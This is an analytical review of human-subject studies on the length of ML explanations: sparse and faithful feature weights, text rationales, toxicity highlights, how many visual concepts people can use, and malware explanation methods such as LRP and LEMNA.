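Each simulated reader was a decision tree, at most two questions deep, that learned a task from ten worked examples. When the task was to predict the model's output, the tree's inputs included the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Readers with an unlimited budget got the full sum, while those with a limited budget got the sum for only the two features with the largest weights, to imitate someone short of time.

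The simulations covered three tasks. Sparse explanations and faithful ones worked equally well for predicting the model's output with an unlimited budget, but sparse ones worked best with a limited budget. Faithful explanations were best for detecting whether the model had used a forbidden feature. Robust explanations were best for answering what-if questions.

Nofshin and colleagues then tested these predictions on people, again with aliens, and used a countdown to create time pressure. They recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving 7 to 13 people for each type of explanation in each experiment. Everyone saw 10 worked examples and then answered 30 questions.

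| Task | Weights shown, sparse and faithful | Best for simulated readers | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a forbidden feature | 2 and about 9.5 | Faithful | Faithful beat every other type (p < 0.01) |
| Answer a what-if question | 2 and 6 | Robust | Robust beat sparse (p < 0.01), and beat the other two only among the top half |
| Predict the output, no countdown | 2 and about 4 | Sparse and faithful | Faithful beat the sparse and robust type (p = 0.01); sparse had no significant lead over any type |
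| Predict the output, countdown | 2 and about 4 | Sparse | No significant differences overall |

The result for forbidden features is the most convincing. The forbidden feature often had a small weight, so the sparse explanation, which kept only the two largest of roughly nine or ten weights, showed it as zero. A reader who trusted that zero would think the model had obeyed the rule. These truncated explanations were also poor in general, since adding up their two weights gave the model's actual decision in only about 55% of cases. The longer list added very little work here, because the reader only had to find one entry and check whether it was zero.

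The advantage of sparse explanations under time pressure is much less certain. Nofshin and colleagues report that people did better with sparse explanations than with faithful ones (p < 0.01), but their table shows no significant difference across all participants, so this result seems to apply only to the top half of each group. That half is about five people per group, selected by the same scores that the test compares. The researchers looked at the top half because participants seemed to split into those who had worked out how to use the explanation and those who were guessing. Even if that is true, the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary reader would do.

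Without the countdown, the experiment was also too small to show that sparse and faithful explanations are equally good. Few people seem to have done the arithmetic. About half of the 156 participants had a prediction task, but only 15 described multiplying the measurements by the weights and adding the results.

The prediction experiments also did not test the effect of leaving out something important. Their model used so few features that two weights could describe each decision, so the sparse explanation was as faithful as the "faithful" one. To make the faithful explanation longer, the researchers gave weights to features that had none, choosing them to change the total as little as possible. The extra weights people saw in the longer list were therefore padding. The two-weight explanation in the forbidden-feature experiment left out weights that the model did use, so the two results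 are compatible.

On the what-if task, some people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out from the examples which measurements raised or lowered the alien's risk score. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which leaves people free to study the examples.

These experiments can show that the best number of weights changes with the task, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers built the models to force a trade-off between the types of explanation, and they tested people only on comparisons where the simulated readers had shown a difference. They suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies differ on how much sparsity helps people predict a model. The length of the longer list could also matter. It had only about four weights here, but eight in the apartment experiments, where people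 predicted the model much better when they saw two weights instead of eight.

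## How much of a text to highlight

Explanations of text classifiers often highlight part of the text, called the rationale. A longer rationale gives the reader more to take in. Many models are designed to find the shortest rationale that still produces the same label, on the assumption that people find short ones easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on film reviews in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, using LimitedInk, a model that can produce rationales of any chosen length.

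### Selecting a rationale of a set length

LimitedInk has two parts, both built on BERT, a pretrained language model. The identifier takes the whole review as input and picks words from it. The classifier receives only those words and predicts whether the review is positive or negative. The two parts train together, so the identifier learns to pick words that lead the classifier to the right label.

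Earlier models of this kind usually decide on each word independently. They can pick "life affirming" and leave out the "not" in front of it. LimitedInk scores each word in context, adds random noise to the scores, and draws one word, with higher-scoring words more likely to come up. It repeats the draw $k$ times and keeps every word that came up at least once. Because a word can come up twice, this gives only roughly $k$ words, so training also includes a penalty. If $m_i$ is 1 for a word in the rationale and 0 for any other word, the penalty is

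$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| + \lambda_2 \lVert \text{sort}(m) - \hat{m} \rVert,$$

where $\hat{m}$ is a list of $n-k$ zeros followed by $k$ ones, for a text of $n$ words. The first term counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours unbroken phrases. In a six-word text, selecting words 2, 3 and 6 makes three switches, while selecting words 2, 3 and 4 makes two. The second term is zero when the rationale has exactly $k$ words.

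Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five highlight lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, the 50% model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90. A classifier that read the full text scored 0.91, and three earlier rationale models scored 0.79 to 0.84.

A LimitedInk rationale is sparse rather than truncated, because the classifier receives only the words in it. But the identifier, which selects those words, receives the whole text, and its selection could itself signal the label. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a method highlights the first word of a text for one label and the second word for the other, which would reveal the label without giving any reason for it.

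### Guessing the label from the rationale alone

For the human study, Shen and colleagues chose 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Participants saw only the rationale, with ellipses in place of the other words. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For comparison, some participants saw randomly chosen passages of the same total length. 110 crowd workers completed 1,169 assignments. Each assignment had five reviews, one at each length, and nobody saw the same review twice.

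The paper plots accuracy and confidence at each length without printing most of the values. It does print the share of negative and positive reviews that people labelled correctly:

| Share of text shown | LimitedInk, negative reviews | LimitedInk, positive reviews | Random words, negative reviews | Random words, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
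| 30% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

With 10% of the text highlighted, Shen and colleagues report that people's overall accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk and 0.63 with random words. (The two LimitedInk values in the table average 0.57, and the researchers don't explain the mismatch.) People were also no more confident with LimitedInk's words than with random ones. Each accuracy figure rests on roughly 580 guesses, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance. The researchers do report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. It is therefore safer to conclude that the shortest rationales were no better than random words than to conclude that they were worse.

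Accuracy was higher with longer rationales. Averaged over positive and negative reviews, accuracy with LimitedInk was about 0.77 when 30% of the text was highlighted and 0.81 at 50%. Shen and colleagues report that accuracy starts to level off at about 40%, whereas most earlier models extract 10% to 30% of the same reviews. They see no clear trend for random words, but the averages in the table rise slowly, from about 0.64 to 0.74. At 50%, LimitedInk's whole advantage over random words came from negative reviews.

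The random passages came from the same reviews as LimitedInk's rationales and matched them in the number of words and, on average, in the number of separate passages, so LimitedInk's advantage at 40% can't come from showing more text. But the baseline doesn't control for where passages begin and end, so a random passage may break off mid-phrase. Measuring how much room for improvement remained would have required a group that read the full reviews.

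The study is also weak evidence of whether people understood the classifier. Because the classifier had labelled every review correctly, participants could do well just by judging the reviewer's opinion. The other words were hidden, so participants couldn't read the text around a phrase like "life affirming", as readers of an ordinary highlight can. Short highlights may work better when the rest of the text is visible.

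Two short highlights of the same decision may have hardly any words in common if they come from different attribution methods, which score each word's importance. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of words that seven such methods selected for a sentiment classifier. LIME's selection shared 11% to 16% of its words with each of the others, while random selection would share 10%. The two most similar methods shared 49%.

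### Learning to predict a classifier from its highlights

In Shen and colleagues' study, people could see the rationale while guessing, so a rationale that revealed the label would have scored well. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, avoided this by having people guess before they saw any explanation. Their classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, which people can do with only about 60% accuracy. One was a linear model, like the one in the toxicity example, and was 87.8% accurate. The other was based on BERT and was 89.8% accurate.

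The 173 participants each had 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two practice ones. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to edit the text to change that label, without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw the classifier's output after every edit. On practice reviews, most groups also saw highlights, which updated as they typed. Control groups saw none, and nobody saw highlights on test reviews.

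| Classifier | Explanation during practice | Correct guesses of the label | Labels flipped by editing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Word weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same, plus 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

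None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. For the linear model, the estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.7, so a modest benefit is still possible. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had also found that none of five explanation methods clearly helped people with text. By the time of the test, participants in that study found it hard to remember what they had learned. Arora and colleagues mixed practice and test reviews to reduce this problem, but still found no benefit.

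The null result for the linear model is striking because its explanation was completely faithful. In the apartment experiments, people predicted a linear model fairly well when they could see its two weights. Here the model had a weight for every word in its vocabulary, and people had to apply what they remembered from 20 reviews to new ones. The new reviews contained words they had never seen highlighted, so they could have failed even if they understood every highlight.

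People paid attention to the highlights. With the linear model, about 40% of their edits changed the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. During practice, they flipped 36.7% of labels with highlights and 8.2% without. In the test, which had no highlights, this advantage almost disappeared. Those who had practiced with highlights still reduced the linear model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the control group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, although the interval in their table includes zero.

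The cue words gave the clearest lasting benefit. To find them, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate the BERT classifier and took the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. People who had seen this list during practice flipped 31.6% of labels in the test, significantly more than the control group. The list was longer than most explanations, but it was the same for every review, so people had repeated chances to learn it. It didn't help them predict labels, perhaps because flipping a label takes only a few influential words, while predicting one requires weighing all of them.

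Ordinary words can also be hard to interpret. In the hotel study, one highlight linked "My" and "family" to fake reviews, which few readers would expect. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words that sentiment classifiers use in unintuitive ways. Without further help, people identified the sentiment a word signalled half the time, no better than chance. Showing them how often each word occurred with each label improved their answers. The researchers deliberately chose puzzling words, so most words in a highlight should be easier to interpret.

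### Minimal and complete rationales in moderation

A minimal rationale can leave out relevant evidence. Suppose a comment calls someone a moron in its first line and a jerk in its last, and either insult alone is enough for a "toxic" label. A minimal rationale needs to include only one. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, argue that this is a problem in content moderation. A moderator who sees only some of the objectionable text may find it harder to decide fairly, and the comment's author, if given the rationale as the reason for removal, may conclude that the other insult was acceptable.

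Their method adds an opponent to a model much like LimitedInk. One network selects words, and a second predicts from those words how likely readers are to see a personal attack. A third network, the opponent, makes the same prediction from the words left over. The selecting network is penalized when the opponent's prediction differs from the one it would make with no text, which discourages leaving insults out of the rationale. The opponent could also base its prediction on the gaps in the leftover text, since comments with many gaps probably contain attacks. To keep the gaps from predicting the answer, half the comments are given another comment's gaps during training, with high-scoring comments paired with low-scoring ones.

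To evaluate the rationales, Carton and colleagues had 40 students mark the personal attacks in 1,089 comments. With the opponent added, the model selected 58% of the words the students had marked, up from 49%. The students had marked 48% of the words the model selected, with or without the opponent. The gain was modest partly because the model already selected more than it needed. When the researchers removed one passage at a time from rationales with several passages, 65% of the removals improved the model's score on its training objective, which rewards short rationales. But the others lowered the score so much that the average effect was negative. The model seems to have included extra passages to reduce the risk of omitting an important one, so training for short rationales does not guarantee minimal ones.

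### Accuracy and effort in judging toxic comments

It was still unclear whether complete rationales help people. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) compared three kinds of highlight. Full highlights came from the 2018 method. Partial highlights kept only the passage that best supported the classifier's prediction. Keyword highlights marked words that a simple linear model identified as toxic, regardless of context.

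Each of 480 crowd workers read 48 Wikipedia comments. For each comment, they guessed what share of an earlier group had rated it toxic, choosing from four equal bands. The researchers included many comments that the classifier had got wrong, to test whether highlights help people catch its mistakes. The classifier chose the right band for only 37.5% of the comments.

| Shown with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
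|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

The paper calls the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. These and the correct answers add up to 100%, so the errors appear to be guesses in a band that is too low or too high.

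Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy, with or without a visible prediction. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one. They suggest that people can already spot potentially toxic phrases and that the hard part is predicting how others will react to them, which a highlight doesn't explain. (Written explanations of a post's implied bias did help people with hard cases in a study by Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, in *BiasX*.)

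Highlighting had a more favourable effect on cognitive burden, which Carton and colleagues measured as time per comment. Showing a prediction added 1.7 seconds (p = 0.045), and adding full highlights to the prediction saved 1.9 seconds (p = 0.032). In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a few participants valued word highlighting for quick reading, though most disliked it as an explanation of a fake-review classifier.

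People may have taken less time because highlights made the comments easier to judge, or because they skipped the rest of the text. When no prediction was shown, full highlights made people choose too low a band more often (p = 0.004) and too high a band less often (p = 0.034). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and missed toxic content elsewhere. However, the experiment doesn't show that people saved time by skipping text, because the increase in low guesses was significant only without a prediction and the time saving was significant only with one.

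Full and partial highlights did not differ significantly in accuracy or time, but the experiment was a weak test of the case for complete rationales. The classifier predicted "nontoxic" for about half the comments, which therefore had little or no highlighting in any version. When a comment had only one highlighted passage, the full and partial versions were identical. Participants also never had to explain a removal to a comment's author, the situation in which a minimal rationale is most misleading according to the 2018 paper.

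## How many visual concepts people can use

A highlighted patch of a photograph is harder to interpret than a highlighted word, because the classifier may have responded to an object, its colour or its texture. Concept-based explanations use named concepts instead, such as "bed" or "grass". *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied how many of these concepts people can use and recommended a limit of 32.

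### An image's score as a sum of concepts

Building such an explanation takes a probe dataset, a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts that appear. Researchers run the classifier on these images and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression with the same kind of penalty as Lasso. Each class gets its own weights and a constant. They introduced the idea to participants with this explanation of "golf course":

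$$2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the photo and 0 if it is not. A photo with only grass and sky scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. A photo with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78, but the weights for "street" give it 5.83, so the explanation predicts "street".

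Like LIME's linear model, this one only approximates the classifier, and it can be wrong in ways the reader cannot see. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

The sums can also be long. In the paper's opening example, the explanation of a bedroom photo has 37 concepts. "Bed" has the largest weight, at 4.2, but that is only about 18% of the total absolute weight. Twenty-three concepts, including coffee table, sconce and ottoman, have negative weights, so anyone calculating the full score has to check that the room doesn't contain them.

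### Finding the concepts and predicting the class

The human study had 125 US crowd workers, most with little knowledge of machine learning. For each photo, they went through a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The page showed explanations for four scene classes and updated each class's score after every tick. The workers then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photos for each class instead of concepts.

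Most groups had 25 people, who each saw ten photos. The 32-concept group had 50 people, who each saw five, because the researchers found that ten made the study too long and overwhelming.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Share of the concepts present that people ticked | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
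| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People given 32 concepts instead of 8 took 2.7 times as long and missed more of the concepts that were present. Ramaswamy and colleagues report standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. If these describe differences between participants, the fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is a little over two standard errors, and the fall from 16 to 32 could easily be due to chance. The recognition measure also ignores concepts ticked incorrectly, so someone who ticked every box would score 100%.

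Prediction accuracy hardly changed with the number of concepts. It was well above the 25% expected from guessing, but only slightly above the result for example photos, which took less time. For the concept groups, the researchers used the class with the highest score given the concepts each person ticked, rather than the answer the person chose. The accuracy figures for these groups therefore measure how well people found the concepts, not whether they could combine the weights or understood the model.

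The researchers used only photos for which the explanation, with the correct concepts ticked, gave the model's actual prediction. A participant who ticked the concepts perfectly would therefore have scored 100% with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. This makes the groups comparable, but it removes the main advantage of longer explanations, which is that they match the model's predictions on more images. The apartment experiments had a similar limitation.

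### Why a named concept still needs decoding

A concept's name tells the reader what to look for, but the reader still has to find it. In the study's practice example, the photo contains a wall, a floor and a person. The two leading classes score as follows:

| | Wall | Floor | Person | Constant | Score | Score if the reader misses the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | +3.54 | +1.63 | +1.25 | +0.02 | 6.44 | 4.81 |
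| Scene 3 | +3.07 | −2.24 | +1.37 | +2.02 | 4.22 | 6.46 |

Overlooking a concept as familiar as a floor changes the prediction from Scene 1 to Scene 3. People in the study missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even when they had only eight to look for.

It is less clear why participants missed more concepts with longer lists. They may have got tired or hurried, since the time per concept fell from 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 with 32. The longer lists may also have contained harder concepts. One of the 32-concept lists included "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name" alongside "wall" and "sky". Comparing how well each group recognised the same eight concepts would help separate these explanations. Missing more concepts didn't reduce prediction accuracy, perhaps because many of the extra concepts had small weights.

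Concepts can be hard for a neural network to recognise too. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features. Median precision was 7.6% across concepts, compared with 37.5% across scenes for the scene classifier. The top five concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder to detect than a bathroom. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it may not be using the toilet to identify the bathroom. A reader could then find every concept correctly and still misunderstand how the model works.

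Some methods show a concept as a set of image snippets and leave the reader to work out what they have in common. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 participants, who rated a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. In one condition, the snippets showed people doing different things in the same position relative to the tracks. This could have suggested that the AI had learned a useful generalisation about what makes a scene dangerous, but participants rated it lower than when the snippets matched the scene exactly, and about the same as when every snippet showed the same wrong action. They did notice when the position relative to the tracks was wrong, which was an important mismatch.

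### Trading simplicity for correctness

At the end of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to choose between explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A bar chart showed the correctness of each explanation, meaning how often its highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction. Explanations with more concepts were generally more correct.

The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33% of participants, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. In total, 94% chose 32 or fewer, and 73% chose 16 or fewer. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while others valued correctness most or thought the gain beyond 16 was too small to justify a longer list. More people might have accepted a longer list if the chart had shown a much larger gain in correctness from 16 to 64 concepts.

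### What the limit of 32 measures

Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their limit with the number of concepts that existing methods use. The original concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts and then computes the class from them, used 112 concepts for birds. Interpretable Basis Decomposition used 660, and NetDissect and Net2Vec used 1,197. At 1.4 seconds per concept, a reader would need nearly three minutes per image to check 112 concepts, 16 minutes for 660 and 29 minutes for 1,197.

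People wouldn't read an explanation by going through every available concept, and not all of these methods require it. NetDissect gives each internal unit of a network only one of 1,197 possible labels. The concept bottleneck model is a fairer comparison because all 112 of its concepts can contribute to a decision.

The number 32 comes mostly from how many concepts people said they would accept, along with the longer times and the researchers' own experience that the 32-concept task was tiring. The study doesn't show that human capacity runs out at 32. Prediction accuracy was about the same with 8 concepts as with 32, and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32. Nobody did the task with 64 concepts, which appeared only in the preference question.

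The interface also affects how many concepts people can use. This one made long lists slower to use by requiring people to judge every concept, even those with very small weights, but it did all the addition for them. In the apartment experiments, people had to do the arithmetic themselves, and most could not use even eight visible weights well. The limit might be far below 32 for someone who has to find the concepts and add them up, and above 32 for someone who only has to check a list that the model has already filled in.

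Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of interface in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. The model had already estimated whether each of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", was present. Because of the 32-concept finding, the researchers put the concepts in a scrollable list so that fewer were visible at first. The experts could correct the model's estimates with sliders, and seven of them did. Their corrections generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept estimates, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Every expert saw the concepts, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helped.

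A second experiment, which did include a comparison group, had 104 non-experts play Blackjack with advice from a model, in eight groups of about 13. With the more accurate model, people who saw its concepts, such as the total of their cards, chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Across both models, the benefit just reached significance (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Adding sliders didn't significantly increase it. These results suggest that people can benefit from concepts when they don't have to find them first, but card totals are much easier to check than features of a skin lesion. Furby and colleagues also didn't vary the number of concepts.

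### The limit as a design setting

Later methods let the designer choose the number of concepts. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that also lets the designer decide how to code each concept. A bed, for example, can be coded as present or absent, as a probability such as 0.74, or as any number. The researchers consider yes-or-no coding the easiest to understand. Based on the earlier study, they used 16 concepts to explain an indoor/outdoor classifier and 32 for classifiers with more classes, but they ran no new test with people.

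Some evidence supports avoiding unfamiliar numbers. In *Help Me Help the AI*, an interview study from 2022, users of a bird identification app liked explanations based on concepts such as "long beak", because birders describe birds in the same way. But some found the numbers overwhelming, and one asked, "Like is 1.7 good?" That participant was asking about a concept's weight, however. Yes-or-no coding simplifies only the concept's value, so readers still have to interpret the weight.

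Simpler coding usually made the explanation less faithful. When UFO fitted explanations to all of the indoor/outdoor classifier's class scores, the average distance from those scores was 4.20 with yes-or-no coding and 0.93 with unrestricted numbers. The distances were 2.95 against 1.26 for one classifier with more classes and 4.12 against 2.20 for another. But when the explanation only had to match the winning class, yes-or-no coding came closer for the indoor/outdoor classifier, with a distance of 7.13 against 15.08. The settings also affected which concepts appeared. For the two classifiers with more classes, the ten most important concepts under one setting typically included only one of the ten under another.

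Researchers also limit the number of concepts to compare models fairly. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced the number of effective concepts, which is the average number a model uses to predict a class. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at about 30 effective concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many concepts make up 95% of the total absolute contribution to a score, averaged over images and classes. With an average of five concepts, its model identified bird species with 73.7% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On skin lesions, accuracy fell more, from 79.4% to 72.8%.

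Using few concepts in an explanation doesn't guarantee that they mean what their names suggest. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names in an earlier method with random words, and the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. The resulting explanations were very short, but their words had nothing to do with the images. This happened because the method labelled each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class.

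Newer human tests mostly examine whether people can interpret individual concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, and *FaCT* (2025) reports a survey with 38 responses about whether single concepts were interpretable. Varying the length of the list as well would require many more participants. *ConSim* (2025) makes larger simulation tests affordable by using language models in place of people, but it doesn't present this as a replacement for human studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also cautions that a language model can bypass the explanation when it predicts the classifier's output. Such a test could completely miss the difficulty of using a long list, because the model can make its prediction without the listed concepts.

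## Malware explanations: 14 features against 2,048

Most people can recognise a floor or a bed in a photo, but few can tell what a line of an Android app's bytecode does. Bytecode is the list of low-level instructions that the phone runs, and some malware classifiers treat every instruction as a feature. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared how much material different explanation methods give an analyst to read, and how well that material accounts for the classifier's decision. They rebuilt four neural network classifiers from earlier research:

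| Classifier | What it detects | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of permissions, function calls, web addresses and similar | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 document properties, such as the number of fonts | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's bytecode instructions, up to 520,000 | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Security flaws in C and C++ code | 50 tokens from a snippet of code | 90.8% |

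The study used six methods to explain the classifiers' decisions. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query the classifier. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a weighted mix of linear models and can push neighbouring features towards similar weights. The other three use the network's internal weights. Gradients measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the units in the layer before, and repeats this layer by layer until every input feature has a share.

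A heatmap on a photograph can highlight thousands of pixels, and the reader sees them as one patch of snow. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an analyst can't examine a large set of security features at once in this way. Their excerpt from one app has thirteen instructions in a row, including invoke-virtual (call a method), move-result-object (keep the object the method returned) and if-eqz (jump if a value is zero). Ordinary apps are full of such instructions, and an analyst can't tell from the instruction names which method the app calls or what it does with the result. To find out, the analyst has to locate the passage in the app and read the code around it.

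### Mass around zero

Warnecke and colleagues measure sparsity by first scaling an explanation's scores to lie between −1 and 1. If $h$ is the normalised histogram of the scaled scores, the mass around zero is

$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx,$$

which is the share of features with scores within $r$ of zero. The toxic-comment example has eleven words, of which five have zero weight. Dividing every weight by the largest, 2.0, gives 1 for "stupid", −0.75 for "thanks", −0.45 for "please" and "sorry", and 0.25 for "you" and "never":

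| r | Words within r of zero | MAZ(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 11 | 100% |

For a sparse explanation, the curve rises steeply near zero and then stays flat. Warnecke and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which is larger for sparser explanations. Apart from rounding in the histogram, this area is 1 minus the average size of the scaled scores. For the comment, it is 1 − 3.15/11, or about 0.71.

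The measure is a share, not a count, so it can be a poor guide to the reader's work. Adding 89 neutral words to the comment would raise the area to 0.97, but the reader would still have the same six words to add up. In an app with 520,000 instructions, the reader would have 520 features to read even if only 0.1% stood out. Scaling also affects the measure, because a single huge score makes all the others look small.

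### Descriptive accuracy

To test whether an explanation highlights the right features, Warnecke and colleagues remove the $k$ features with the highest scores and run the classifier again. Descriptive accuracy is the new score for the class $c$ that the classifier originally chose:

$$\text{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c.$$

Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the classifier depended on the removed features. In the toxicity example, deleting "thanks" flips the label but deleting "form" changes nothing, so a method that ranked "form" first would do badly. For bytecode, the researchers replace instructions with ones that do nothing. The result may be unlike any real app, and some of the fall in the score could come from that rather than from losing the features.

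A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other because descriptive accuracy depends only on the order of the features, while mass around zero depends only on the sizes of the scores. Shuffling an explanation's scores among the features at random would leave its sparsity unchanged but make its top features meaningless. Squaring the scaled scores while keeping their signs would make the explanation sparser without changing its descriptive accuracy.

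The results for DAMD, again as areas under the curves, include a clear case of a sparse explanation that is inaccurate:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Mass around zero (higher is sparser) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.499 | 0.999 |
| LRP | 0.504 | 0.964 |
| Gradients | 0.858 | 0.949 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.833 |
| SHAP | 0.966 | 0.713 |
| LEMNA | 0.983 | 0.625 |

Gradients produced explanations almost as sparse as LRP's, but removing its top instructions lowered the classifier's score much less. On VulDeePecker, LIME narrowly had the best descriptive accuracy (0.571, against 0.574 for integrated gradients, where lower is better), but its explanations were the second densest, after LEMNA's. In an extreme case from Drebin+, SHAP gave every feature of an app a score of zero, which is as sparse as an explanation can be but gives the analyst no information.

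### Fourteen instructions or 2,048

The paper's main example of the difference is a malicious app from the GoldDream family. After scaling, 14 instructions scored above 0.2 with LRP, compared with 2,048 with LEMNA. Warnecke and colleagues call examining the longer list by hand "tedious", but they didn't time anyone doing it.

If an analyst needed 30 seconds per instruction, LRP's list of 14 would take 7 minutes. LEMNA's list of 2,048 would take about 17 hours, which is more than two working days for one app. Even 30 seconds may be too long for routine work. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which professional analysts often classified a whole file in less time than that. At 3 seconds per instruction, LRP's list would take 42 seconds and LEMNA's would take 1 hour 42 minutes.

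The ratio of 146 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference in effort. LEMNA tends to give neighbouring instructions similar weights, so its 2,048 features are likely to include long unbroken passages, which an analyst can read faster than scattered lines. The analyst could also read only LEMNA's top 14 features, but that list would often be misleading because LEMNA had the worst descriptive accuracy on DAMD.

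LEMNA's settings may have contributed to the result. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 altered copies of each input, which is very few for estimating the effects of up to 520,000 instructions. Across repeated runs on the same DAMD apps, LEMNA's top 50 instructions overlapped by less than 2% on average, and LIME's by 4%. Even on Mimicus+, which has only 135 features, fewer than half of LIME's top ten stayed the same between runs. More copies might have made the explanations steadier, but LEMNA already took over 11 minutes per DAMD app on average, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LRP.

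The comparison of 14 features with 2,048 is one example, chosen to show a contrast, with one threshold and one set of settings. The averages for DAMD are better evidence that LRP's explanations were usually sparser.

### What the short lists still required

Warnecke and colleagues report that LRP and integrated gradients made it possible to examine all the relevant instructions "with moderate effort". In the GoldDream app, the highlighted sequence was part of a method that intercepts text messages and phone calls and saves the details in local files, which the malware later sends to an external server. This behavior isn't apparent from the instruction names, so the researchers had to find the sequence in the app and work out what the surrounding code did.

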